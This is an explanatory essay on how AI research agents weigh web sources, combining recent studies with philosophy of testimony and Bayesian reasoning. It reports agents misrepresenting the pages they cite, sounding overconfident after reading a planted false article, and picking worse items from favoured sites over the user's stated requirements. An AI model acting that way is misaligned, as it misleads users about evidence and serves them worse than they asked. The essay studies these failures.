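# How AI research agents should decide which sources to trust

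## What does it mean for a research agent to trust a source?

An AI research agent is a language model that searches the web, opens some of the pages it finds and writes an answer with citations. It works over several steps and chooses its own queries. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer these agents as "deep research" products, and ordinary chatbots with a search tool do a shorter version of the same work. Users take the citations as a sign that the answer is based on real evidence. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that they rarely check the cited pages themselves, so the agent has to do much of the work of deciding which sources to believe.

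The source of a statement can be a page, its author, the site that carries it or the institution behind the site. These can differ in quality. A careful author may write for an unreliable site, and a respected institution may leave an outdated page online for years. A research agent usually cannot rerun a clinical trial or inspect an archive itself, so it has to rely on sources to some degree.

### One task, step by step

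Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built 1,000 small collections of fictional documents and had ten models search them. Because the people and events are invented, a model cannot answer from memory. One question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003, and the right answer is Ines Ashdown. Of the 20 documents in that collection, three support Ashdown, two support a wrong candidate, Maren Morrow, and fifteen are irrelevant. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could make up to three tool calls.

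It used one to search for the symposium's 2003 director. The search returned a "bulletin" naming Morrow, then a set of "recollections" naming Ashdown, then an irrelevant page. When Xiao and Yu swapped the top two results and changed nothing else, nine of the ten models gave the wrong name detectably more often with the wrong document on top, by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence in full and did no searching, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. This contrast suggests, but does not establish, that agents that have to search treat a high rank as a reason to believe a document, because the two set-ups differ in other ways too.

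The wording of the query also affects which documents the search returns. In a separate experiment, when the user offered a wrong guess and asked the agent to check it, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna fell by 43.5 points, largely because its searches returned the opposing documents much less often. On the open web, the search engine also has a large effect. Seo and colleagues compared ten models from five companies and found that differences between the companies explained 96% of the variation in how suitable the cited sources were. Models from the same company share a search system, which probably determines much of this suitability before the model reads anything.

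Next the agent chooses what to open. The Stellenbrook agent opened both the bulletin and the recollections, which used up its budget. Other agents were less thorough, and some gave wrong answers as a result. Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong name in the 58 trials where it opened a document supporting the right one, even with the wrong document ranked first. In the 142 trials where it opened no such document, it gave the wrong name 43% of the time.

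The agent then has to weigh pages that conflict. The Stellenbrook agent now had one page for each name and little besides the titles to tell them apart. A reader who judged by document type would probably choose the official bulletin over somebody's recollections, and would be wrong in this case. The agent reported the conflict and picked neither name. MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, was readier to commit. It opened a document supporting the right answer in 181 trials and still chose the wrong answer in 66% of them. Telling an agent to look for evidence against its favoured answer doesn't always help. In the wrong-guess experiment, that instruction made GLM-5 about 30 points more accurate but made MiniMax 10.5 points less accurate, even though MiniMax opened more of the opposing documents than before.

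An agent on the open web must also decide what to cite. Seo and colleagues describe a medical question about fish oil and vitamin A on which all ten models reached the same conclusion, so a user who read only the answers could not have told the models apart. But Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of those citations misrepresented the page they pointed to.

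The last decision is how confident to sound. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, opened only the top search result, a false article planted by the experimenters. It then stopped and gave the article's figure with 90% confidence, though one more search would have found three accurate articles. A broader comparison, *Look It Up* (2025), found that web search made models more accurate overall but also overconfident. Two standard measures of the error in GPT-5-mini's stated confidence more than doubled once it could search. Longer research seems to reduce overconfidence somewhat. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues found less of it in deep-research modes than in ordinary AI search, though answers to debate questions stayed one-sided.

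### Three questions about a citation

A user who asks whether a citation is any good may be asking any of three things:

- **Citation support:** does the cited page exist, and does it contain what the agent attributes to it?
- **Truth:** is the page right?
- **Publisher reliability:** how often is this publisher right about matters of this kind?

Most studies so far have measured citation support, meaning whether a cited page backs up the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports and compared each cited claim with the page it cited. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. More searching lowered the share of supported claims. Between two tool calls and 150, it fell from 79%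 to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Onweller and colleagues call this comparison "Fact Check", which can mislead because it checks only whether the page supports the claim, not whether the page is correct. Suppose a supplement seller's blog overstates the safe dose of a vitamin, and an agent repeats the figure exactly and links to the blog. The link works, and the page is on topic and supports the claim, so the citation gets full marks even though the reader gets the wrong dose.

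Seo and colleagues graded 761,495 citations on whether the page supported the claim and whether the type of source suited the subject. They judged that 30.6% misrepresented the page and that 27.1% came from an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog on a medical question. Models that were better at choosing suitable sources tended to be worse at representing them accurately. GPT-5 drew only 8.0% of its citations from unsuitable sources but misrepresented 42.3% of the pages it cited, while Claude Haiku drew 30.1% from unsuitable sources and misrepresented 12.3%.

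But suitability is a rough stand-in for publisher reliability. The grade depends on the subject and the type of publication, so every personal blog gets the same mark on a medical question, whether a toxicologist or a salesman writes it. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scheme that separately scores a page's factual accuracy, its author, its owner and its domain's reputation. But a language model assigns the accuracy score, partly based on whether the page cites support for its claims. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that no current benchmark audits the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

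### Trust as reliance, and two ways to misplace it

Philosophers often reserve the word "trust" for something more than reliance. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes Karen Jones's view that one can rely on a chair or the weather but can trust only things that have wills, among which Jones includes firms and government bodies. A simpler notion is enough for deciding what to believe. An agent trusts a source on some matter to the degree that the agent changes its estimate of how likely a claim is to be true when the source states it.

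The degree to which an agent trusts a source should match the source's reliability, meaning the share of its statements, of a given kind and in given conditions, that are true. A tax authority, for example, deserves heavy reliance on filing deadlines but much less on whether its own reforms have worked. Gresham College's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor* makes the related point that trust is valuable to the person who places it only if it is well placed. Misplaced trust is valuable mainly to people who want to deceive.

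An agent can err by believing a bad source or by dismissing a good one. Safety discussions tend to focus on the first error, and there is evidence that agents are prone to it. *DeepStress* (2026) degraded the documents available to search agents. Every system tested still gave answers in many runs where all the documents carried blatant signs of low credibility, and one system, Search-R1, hardly changed its behaviour as those signs grew worse.

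Rejecting good sources gets less attention than trusting bad ones and may do as much harm. *Estimation of the acceptance rate of fake news and reliable information* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022) estimates from earlier experiments that people accept about 60% of true news and 30% of fake news. If 95 of every 100 items a reader sees are true, then at those rates the reader rejects 38 true items and accepts one or two false ones. An agent that became more suspicious of every source would reject even more true items. Which mistake matters more also depends on the stakes, since accepting one false dosage can do more harm than rejecting many true news stories.

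### What a single statement is worth

Probability theory gives an exact account of how far a statement should move a belief. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule for updating them, which comes to:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

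The likelihood ratio is the probability that the source would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would make the statement if the claim were false.

If a source asserts a claim 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, its likelihood ratio is 90/10, or 9. An agent that gives the claim a 20% probability before seeing the source's assertion has odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9 to 4, which is a probability of 9/13, or about 69%. Counting cases gives the same result. Of 1,000 such claims, 200 are true, and the source asserts 180 of them. The other 800 are false, and it asserts 80 of those. So 180 of its 260 assertions, or about 69%, are true.

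If a claim starts at even odds, the source's statement raises its probability to 90%, but if the claim starts at 1%, the same statement raises it only to about 8%. A source's reliability, meaning the share of its statements that are true, therefore depends partly on how surprising its subject matter is. The likelihood ratio measures the quality of the source separately from the plausibility of the claim.

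| Asserts the claim if true | Asserts the claim if false | Likelihood ratio | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| 9% | 1% | 9 | 69% |
| 66% | 34% | 1.9 | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 10% | 90% | 1/9 | 3% |

A source that rarely makes claims can be as informative as one that often does, provided their likelihood ratios are the same. A source that is equally likely to assert a claim whether it is true or false has a ratio of 1. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, a paper in formal epistemology, calls such a source a randomizer. Its reports should not change an agent's beliefs. A source that is more likely to assert a claim when it is false than when it is true has a ratio below 1. It is still useful to an agent that knows this, because its assertions count against the claim.

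An agent that mistakes a randomizer for a source with a ratio of 9 ends up at 69% when it should have stayed at 20%, and one that makes the opposite mistake stays at 20% when it should have gone to 69%.

### The numbers an agent does not have

An agent rarely knows either percentage in the ratio. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) explains why with the example of a pregnancy test. The maker tries the test on many women, waits to see who is pregnant, and counts the hits and false alarms. This works because the same kind of outcome recurs and somebody records it. A weather service has such a record, but someone who wrote a page about one symposium in 2003 does not, and the agent may never encounter that writer again.

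Hahn and colleagues describe three ways people judge a source whose reliability they don't know. They may look for indirect cues that went with accuracy in other cases. They may assume that all such sources are moderately reliable, say 66%, which would raise the agent's confidence in the claim in the example from 20% to only 33%. Or they may judge the source by how plausible its claims are. If somebody insists that the Earth is flat, the idea becomes very slightly more credible, but the person becomes much less credible.

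In simulations by Hahn and colleagues, agents that judged sources by the plausibility of their claims were about as accurate as agents that gave every source the same fixed trust. But they were more likely to split into camps with opposite, near-certain beliefs, even when they never communicated with one another. Some philosophers have defended this way of judging sources as rational, but it may lead a research agent to discount an accurate but surprising report twice, first because the claim looks unlikely and then because the source looks less trustworthy for having made it.

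The starting probability is uncertain too, because it comes from what the model learned in training, which may be out of date or wrong. When several pages agree, the agent also needs to know whether some of them copied from others, because copies add no independent evidence.

An agent can estimate what is missing in four main ways. It can go by the reputation of the site, using the standing of the whole domain as an estimate for each page. It can read laterally, leaving the page early to find out from other sites who is behind it and what they are known for. It can look for corroboration, counting only sources that reached the claim independently, so that several modest likelihood ratios multiply into a large one. Or it can ask how the statement was produced, whether by measurement, eyewitness report or guesswork, and how often that process produces true statements. Philosophers called process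 reliabilists ask the same question about beliefs in general.

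## What justifies believing a source one cannot check?

An agent that finds a statement on an unfamiliar page has to assume something about how reliable whoever made it is, often without knowing their track record. Philosophers have debated since the eighteenth century what a person in that position may assume. They use the word "testimony" for any statement offered as information, in speech or in writing. Its source is usually a speaker or author, and sometimes an institution.

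The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* introduces the dispute with two people who tell you that your team won last night. One is a friend you know to be a reliable sports reporter, and believing her is plainly reasonable. The other is a stranger you have no reason to doubt and no particular reason to believe. Reductionists hold that to believe the stranger, you need positive reasons to think he is reliable. They think learning from others reduces to perception, memory and inference: you hear a report, remember how similar reports turned out, and infer that this one is probably true. Anti-reductionists hold that you may believe the stranger by default, much as you believe your eyes, unless you have a reason for doubt.

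A strict reductionist gives an unknown source a likelihood ratio of 1, so hearing a claim from it doesn't change the odds that the claim is true. An anti-reductionist starts with a ratio above 1. Philosophers argue about whether a belief is justified and rarely mention numbers, but an agent has to choose a ratio or act as if it had chosen one.

### Trust that has to be earned

In *Of Miracles* (1748), the philosopher David Hume argues that trust in witnesses rests entirely on experience. We believe reports because we have usually found that they match the facts, so our trust should vary with how reliable each kind of report has proved. Hume also thinks we should be suspicious when witnesses contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, have a stake in what they claim, or speak too hesitantly or too vehemently. Most of this applies to web pages with little change.

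Experience can mislead, though. Hume describes an Indian prince who had never seen frost and refused to believe the first accounts of it. Hume thinks the prince reasoned correctly, since such a strange claim required very strong testimony, but he was still wrong. A language model is in much the same position when it reads about something unprecedented that happened after its training ended.

The Australian philosopher C.A.J. Coady raised the best-known objection to Hume in 1992. I may need Bill to confirm what Alice says, and Carly to confirm that Bill is honest, and the chain either comes back to Alice or never ends. Nobody has personally checked more than a small fraction of what they believe about history or medicine. If people must show from their own experience that others generally tell the truth before trusting them, hardly anyone is entitled to trust what others say.

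In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker (1994) concedes that nobody can show that testimony as a whole is reliable without relying on testimony, but she denies that anybody has to. A hearer needs evidence only that the speaker is trustworthy in making a particular statement, meaning sincere and competent on the point at issue. That evidence can come from anywhere except the speaker's own word. Trustworthiness is judged statement by statement because somebody who is wrong about most things can still be right about what he had for breakfast, and a generally accurate person can be a poor witness where her feelings are involved.

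The Stanford Encyclopedia states the reductionist requirement more strictly than Fricker does. It requires that the hearer's reasons not rest on testimony at all, even indirectly. No language model could meet that standard, because nearly everything it has learned comes from text that people wrote. But it can meet Fricker's requirement by using what it has learned from some sources to judge another.

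Fricker says that a hearer should always assess the speaker, but she doesn't require a background check. The hearer may presume that the speaker is sincere while watching for signs of deceit. The hearer may also presume competence, but only on matters about which people are nearly always right, such as their own names or a familiar object in front of them. On anything else, the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. Most questions that people ask research agents fall into this second category, so under Fricker's rules an agent would usually need to find out something about an author before believing a page.

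Her presumption of sincerity also looks weaker online. Fricker thinks that skilled deceivers are rare and that hearers often detect lies from tone and manner without knowing how. But a web page has no tone of voice, and anyone with something to sell can commission honest-sounding copy. The presumption is open to doubt even face to face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several philosophers cite psychological evidence that people are poor at spotting false statements. They conclude that if justified trust depended on this skill, we would have few justified beliefs. Others dispute their reading of the evidence.

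Fricker's account can help an agent avoid discounting a surprising report twice, the danger described earlier. She says the hearer should estimate the speaker's trustworthiness before considering how likely the claim is, and then weigh that estimate against the other evidence. An agent that did this would count the claim's implausibility only once, in the starting odds. It could still lower its estimate of the source's trustworthiness afterwards and use the new estimate to judge the source's next claim.

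### Trust by default

In *The Philosophy of Reid*, a later edition of his writings, Thomas Reid argues against Hume's view that trust in what others say comes from experience. If it did, Reid says, small children would trust least and the most experienced adults would trust most, but we see the reverse. He concludes that people have an innate tendency to believe others, which experience gradually restrains. He thinks this tendency works because people also have an innate tendency to speak the truth. Even of the greatest liars he writes that "where they lie once, they speak truth a hundred times". Without default trust, he adds, most people could find no reason to believe even a thousandth of what they hear.

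Like Hume, Reid thinks the number, character and disinterestedness of witnesses can greatly strengthen testimony, especially if the witnesses could not have colluded. They differ mainly over whether a hearer should start by trusting what a witness says.

Reid's premise is hard to apply to the web. He says that people tell the truth when nothing tempts them to lie, but many web pages exist because somebody profits from what readers believe, and a search engine selects which pages the agent sees. A defender of default trust could reply that most published statements are true anyway. That may well be right, but it relies on how often such statements have proved true, which is a kind of evidence Hume would accept.

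Some anti-reductionists have looked for an argument that does not depend on testimony's track record. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady argues that a public language would be impossible unless testimony were reliable. If people's reports bore no regular relation to the facts, a learner could never work out what the words meant. This is a good argument that most ordinary statements are true, but it gives an agent little help in deciding whether to trust a particular supplement seller. Fricker makes the general point that circumstances can make a statement doubtful even if most statements are true.

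Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs Tyler Burge's argument in two steps. First, an intelligible statement is a sign that a rational being produced it. Second, rationality is a sign of truth, because rational beings form mostly true beliefs. So an intelligible statement is a sign of truth, and we may accept it unless we have stronger reasons not to.

The obvious objection is that rational people lie when it suits them. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anybody's interests, so a liar, however shrewd, is not fully rational. Graham objects that having a function does not guarantee performing it reliably. A rabbit's sense of danger, for example, may give mostly false alarms and still keep the rabbit alive. He also argues that reason could have the function of reaching the truth without having the function of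 passing it on to others.

Burge's argument requires a rational source, though not necessarily a human one. Language models have made intelligible prose very easy to produce, and someone who uses a model to fill a website may not care whether the text is true. Readers can then no longer infer from a clear, grammatical paragraph that somebody had reasons for believing it, so the first step of Burge's argument fails.

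The standard objection to all these views is that they permit gullibility. Fricker's example is an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. In an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, you see aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which says that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no evidence that the aliens use English words as we do. Believing the notebook seems irrational, even though you also have no evidence that it is false or that the aliens are unreliable.

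Some anti-reductionists respond by requiring hearers to stay alert for reasons to doubt. Fricker thinks this gives up most of the original position, since watching a speaker for signs of unreliability is hardly different from assessing the speaker. The two sides then recommend similar conduct in practice, and differ mainly when an agent has looked for information about a page and found none. Reductionists would have the agent withhold belief, which seems to be the better policy on the open web, where an author can hide an interest by not mentioning it.

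Burge's view also poses a problem for research agents. Graham explains that, for Burge, a hearer can remain entitled to believe what they are told even where liars are common, as long as the hearer has no sign of this. An agent deceived by a perfect forgery would then have done nothing wrong. That may excuse the agent, but a user who acts on its answer needs the answer to be right.

### From the hearer's reasons to the process

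Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper *What Is Justified Belief?* moved the question of justification away from the reasons a believer can give. His theory, process reliabilism, is that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Conee and Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) quotes his examples: wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly don't. The believer need not know which kind of process produced the belief. Fricker, in *Unreliable Testimony*, calls reliabilism the dominant theory in contemporary analytic epistemology, although in her earlier paper she prefers a theory that requires people to be able to defend what they believe.

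Testimony involves at least two processes, one that leads the speaker to make a statement and one that leads the hearer to accept it. Sanford Goldberg argues that how good the hearer's belief is depends on both. In his example, Wilma has known Fred for years as a reliable speaker, and Fred tells her that Barney has been at a stonecutters' conference all day. In one version Fred knows this. In the other he is making something up for the first time in his life, and by luck Barney really was there. Wilma listens with equal care in both versions and ends up with the same true belief, but she seems to have knowledge only in the first. Nothing in her own head differs, so Goldberg attributes the difference to what went on in Fred's.

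Two agents might take identical steps, open pages from the same agency and find nothing wrong, even though the first agent's page gives a figure that an official looked up and the second's gives one that an official invented. On Goldberg's view, the first agent's answer is better, however carefully the second agent read. Careful reading can filter out some bad statements, but it cannot make the way a statement was produced more reliable.

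Lackey's best-known case is about a teacher who makes reliable statements that she does not believe. Stella, a creationist, teaches biology to nine- and ten-year-olds. She has read the textbooks and tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and her pupils seem to learn it from her. Many philosophers had held that speakers can pass on only knowledge they have, and Stella does not know this, because knowing something requires believing it. Lackey instead judges the case by whether Stella's statements are reliable. A defender of the older view could answer that the textbook writers do know it and that Stella merely relays their knowledge. Even so, someone who judged the lesson by Stella's own beliefs would reject a true statement.

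This approach suits institutions, which often publish things that no single employee believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a 2002 report by the UN's population commission, whose members had divided up the work. Until they read the report, none of them believed its combined claim about population trends in North, Central and South America, or had enough evidence for it. Readers therefore couldn't judge the claim by a believer's sincerity, but they could still ask how the commission gathered and checked its figures.

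But reliabilism also has trouble with ignorance. In a case from the philosopher David Barnett, Rebecca tells you that traffic is bad on one highway and Umar tells you that another is clear. Rebecca is reliable and Umar isn't, but you can't tell which of them is reliable. Some versions of reliabilism imply that you are justified in believing Rebecca and not Umar, which seems odd when you have no more reason to believe one than the other. A reliabilist might accept this and say that Rebecca's statement is the better basis for a belief. That gives a standard for judging a choice afterwards, but it doesn't help a driver choose a road or an agent choose between two unfamiliar pages.

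### Which process?

Measuring how often a process produces true statements requires specifying the process. Conee and Feldman use the example of Smith, who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The chain of events that leads from the tree to her belief happens only once, so only a type of process can have a success rate. This chain belongs to many types with widely different success rates, such as forming a belief by sight, identifying a tree from the shape of its leaves, or identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window). Philosophers call the question of which type to use the generality problem.

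Suppose an agent is reading a health agency's page about a supplement, and someone has checked samples of earlier statements. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Process that produced the statement | Statements checked | Share true | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government site | 2,000 | 92% | 91–93% |
| This agency | 200 | 96% | 92–98% |
| This agency on this topic | 20 | 70% | 48–85% |
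| This page since its last edit | 0 | unknown | unknown |

All four descriptions are accurate, but they support very different levels of trust. The broad categories have plenty of data but mix statements produced in different ways. The narrow ones fit the case better but have little or no track record. An edit can also make the earlier record irrelevant, as when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rewrote its page on vaccines and autism in 2025.

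Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general principle, it must give sensible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and it must not covertly rely on another standard, for instance by sorting beliefs by whether they have good evidence. They find that everyday categories, scientific categories and appeals to context all fail, and conclude that process reliabilism looks hopeless. Other philosophers are less pessimistic about context. Mark Heller points out that people use the word "reliable" without difficulty even though everything belongs to many types.

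An agent only needs an estimate that works well enough, not a general theory of justification. One common statistical method is to start with the record for the broader category and adjust the estimate using the narrower record. If the agent counts the agency's overall record of 96% as worth 20 extra statements, its estimate for this topic becomes (14 + 19.2)/40, or 83%. If it counts that record as worth 100 statements, the estimate is 92%. The generality problem remains because somebody has to choose the weight, but developers can test different weights against claims whose truth they know.

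A source's type should be chosen before the agent meets the claim in question. Conee and Feldman object to picking a type case by case to get the verdict one already wanted, and an agent could easily pick types this way. It could call a page "a government site" to justify accepting a claim, or call the same page "an agency with a poor record on supplements" to justify rejecting it.

### A good source among forgeries

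Goldman made another example famous in 1976. Henry is driving through the countryside and correctly identifies a barn. Unknown to him, the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look just like barns from the road, and he happens to be looking at the only real one. His belief is true, but many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, because he would have said the same about any of the fakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, over all or many uses of a method, from local reliability, in situations close to the present one. Henry's eyesight is globally reliable but locally unreliable for identifying barns.

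Suppose a search returns ten copies of a drug leaflet that look equally genuine, but nine are forgeries with the wrong dose. An agent that opens one at random and gets the genuine leaflet will report the right dose, but only by luck, because the same method would give the wrong dose nine times out of ten. For similar reasons, some philosophers say that a hearer can learn from one speaker's testimony only if other speakers nearby are reliable too.

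The case matters for anyone who tests agents, even if a user with the right dose may not care whether it counts as knowledge, and not everyone agrees about Henry. A tester who marked only that answer would find nothing wrong. Finding out whether the agent can tell the real leaflet from forgeries takes repeated runs with forgeries in the results. An agent that went to the drug regulator's own site for the leaflet would probably do much better than one that compared the ten copies by eye.

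### What an agent can check

Dan Sperber and six colleagues argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Some assess whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, while others check whether the content fits with what the hearer already believes. They see vigilance as the basis of trust rather than its opposite, much as people on a busy street can relax about collisions because everyone is paying some attention to everyone else.

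An agent can imitate both kinds of check, but the DeepStress experiments suggest that it may not do so unless prompted. Checks on content also depend on what the model already believes, so it can reject a true report, as the Indian prince did when he was told about frost.

Goldman took up the harder case of a layperson who has to choose between two experts who disagree. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) he listed five kinds of evidence that the layperson might use:

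- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each side
- what other experts think of the two, including any formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records.

A research agent is better placed than most laypeople to judge arguments because it can often follow technical reasoning and redo a calculation, but it cannot see data that an author has left out. It can also count the experts on each side, although Goldman warned that extra believers add nothing if they merely repeat someone else. Credentials are easy to look up, but to use them the agent has to trust the institution that awarded them.

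Searching for a source's interests is promising because funding statements, company registers and lists of board members are often public. A supplement seller's interest may be plain from the shop on the same site. The agent should lower its trust in proportion to the interest it finds, since interested parties also say true things. Finding no interest is weaker evidence, because some people hide theirs.

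Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence. But a layperson seems to need expertise to tell whether an expert was right. His answer was that some expert claims become easy to check later. For example, someone who can't calculate when an eclipse will occur can still check an astronomer's prediction by standing in the right place on the day. An agent can similarly compare an institution's old forecasts with what happened. This takes several searches for each source, and an agent that keeps no record between tasks has to repeat them every time. A developer could do the work once and store the results by institution and topic.

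An astronomer's good record on eclipses is little reason to trust their views on nutrition, and even within a field, some factual claims never become easy to check. Fricker thinks that an explanation of why a speaker made a particular statement is a better guide than the speaker's past accuracy, and should override it when the two conflict. For example, a company's accurate annual accounts are weak evidence for its claim that its product is safe, because auditors check the accounts and the company gains from the claim.

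Once an agent has settled on an expert, it still has to decide what to do with its other evidence. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's word replaces one's own reasons on the matter. Lackey objects that somebody with an otherwise reliable pastor would be justified in believing him when he says that women are inherently inferior to men. She thinks people should instead weigh an authority's word as a strong reason alongside their others. Lackey's rule is safer for a research agent, because an agent that followed Zagzebski's rule and took an official page as its authority would set aside the evidence that could show the page to be wrong.

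## Which sources do today's agents favour, and what sways them?

Language models favour some sources over others even without a rule about which to trust. Their preferences mostly follow public reputation, and models from different companies largely share them. But a model's stated rating of a source poorly predicts how much that source will affect its choices, and models often fail to use what they can tell about a source's quality.

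### The same text under different names

The simplest way to detect a source preference is to keep the text the same and change the source's name. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) did this with twelve small models released in 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1-Mini. The researchers paired news stories that had the same meaning, put a different outlet's name on each, and asked the models which story showed higher journalistic standards. They ran similar tests with research papers from different journals and products from different online shops.

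Several models strongly and consistently favoured some source names over others. Larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the sources similarly. The type of source also matters. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that 11 of 13 models preferred governments and newspapers to social media users and other individuals.

The models' preferences also varied with the subject, much as a well-informed person's would. When Khan and colleagues attached the name of the *New England Journal of Medicine* to medical papers, models chose it 96% of the time, but on computer vision papers they chose it 19% of the time. Models chose the electronics chain Best Buy in 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries.

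Khan and colleagues also asked the models which sources they preferred, and compared these stated preferences with the models' choices. The two rankings agreed closely for some models and types of source and poorly for others, and the stated preferences were generally stronger. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini favoured news accounts with fewer followers on X, but when choosing between stories it favoured those with more. Developers who want to know which sources an agent will favour therefore need to test its choices under conditions close to real use.

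The follower counts came from a test in which Khan and colleagues replaced each source's name with a credential. Every model preferred a higher h5-index, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal. (A journal has an h5-index of 50 if 50 of its articles from the past five years have at least 50 citations each.) Some models preferred sources with more followers, while others preferred fewer. Khan and colleagues treat a preference for more followers as the rational one, which is debatable because popular accounts can be inaccurate. The results for age are harder to defend, because models often treated an outlet described as a certain number of years old differently from one "established in" the corresponding year.

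Models also had trouble recognising the same source under a different name. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. The organisation is equally reliable under either name, so at least one of those figures must be wrong as a measure of how much to trust it.

Khan and colleagues then tested models on real news from AllSides, a website that groups articles about the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. For each of 3,855 events, a model had to choose one of three articles. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and much of this preference came from the outlets' names. When they put those names on right-leaning articles, models still tended to choose the articles with those names. Telling models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes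 strengthened the preference.

### Choosing among live search results

In an ordinary search, no two sites offer identical text, so a model that often picks Booking.com may be finding better hotels there. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026) tested for source preference under these conditions. It used 12 agent models, mostly their makers' lighter ones, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The agents handled 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for accommodation and 2,536 for research papers. For each request, an agent wrote its own query, received up to ten live results and selected those worth showing to the user. It saw only titles, snippets and web addresses, and could not open any pages.

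To make a fair comparison, Song and colleagues listed each request's requirements, such as a blue shirt that is machine-washable and costs under $50. A separate language model, which saw no site names or addresses, marked which requirements each result met. The researchers then paired results from different sites that met exactly the same requirements. They also reran each choice with the list rotated, until every result had appeared in every position.

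A site that mostly competes with unpopular sites will look popular, so Song and colleagues gave each site a rating, β, that takes account of its opponents, as chess ratings do. For a pair of items from sites A and B, the chance that the agent picks only A's item is proportional to e^(β_A), the chance that it picks only B's is proportional to e^(β_B), and a third term covers ties. They used the ratings to calculate a score for each site. A score of +10 means that the agent would pick the site's items 10 percentage points more often than those of an average site.

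Song and colleagues reported scores for the four most common sites in each of the three areas, which gives 144 combinations of model and site. The model had a statistically clear preference for or against the site in 110 of them. The median score was +15 points for preferred sites and −18 for avoided ones. For 10 of the 12 sites, no model preferred the site while another avoided it. Scores for arXiv, an online archive of research papers, ranged from +16 to +34, while Facebook scored between −19 and −52 for accommodation. It is harder to explain why all 12 models preferred Walmart but only two preferred Target, which is also a general retailer. Newer models had stronger preferences in Qwen and Llama, the two families where the researchers could compare generations.

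These preferences could outweigh the user's requirements. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met exactly one more requirement than the other and the agent picked only one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the typical agent picked the worse item 68% of the time. It did so 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when it had no clear preference about the sites.

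The 68% probably overstates the harm to users. The judging model counted a requirement as met only if the title or snippet showed it. A hotel on Booking.com may have a pool that the snippet doesn't mention, so some of the "worse" items may have been just as good. But incomplete snippets could affect both figures, and they can't easily explain the whole gap between 68% and 2%.

Two further tests showed that the names themselves affected the choices. In one, Song and colleagues hid all site names and addresses and reran the same searches with 11 of the models. Scores for preferred sites fell by 5.8 points on average, and scores for avoided sites rose by 5.9. The preferences weakened but did not disappear, so some of the original effect must come from other differences between the items. Restoring just the web address brought back most of the lost effect.

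In the other test, they swapped the addresses within pairs of equally good items. Depending on the model, agents were 19 to 65 points more likely to choose the same product when it had a preferred shop's address. The effect was smaller for research papers (9 to 21 points) and for accommodation (2 to 24 points), where three models showed no statistically clear effect.

Commercial products lean towards well-known sites too. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (September 2026) found that the sites chatbots cited ranked higher on Tranco, a measure of popularity, than their search results did overall. This is not direct evidence that the chatbots chose more accurate sites. *Answer Bubbles* (March 2026) found that Google's AI Overviews drew heavily on the Wikipedia pages they cited and much less on pages from the forums Reddit and Quora. This may be partly because assertive,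 explanatory prose is easier to take facts from.

### How an agent might come to rely on a name

Song and colleagues propose two explanations, one of which is that models learn the preference in training. If trainers reward a model for choosing better products, and those often come from Amazon, the model may learn to look for Amazon instead of checking the products.

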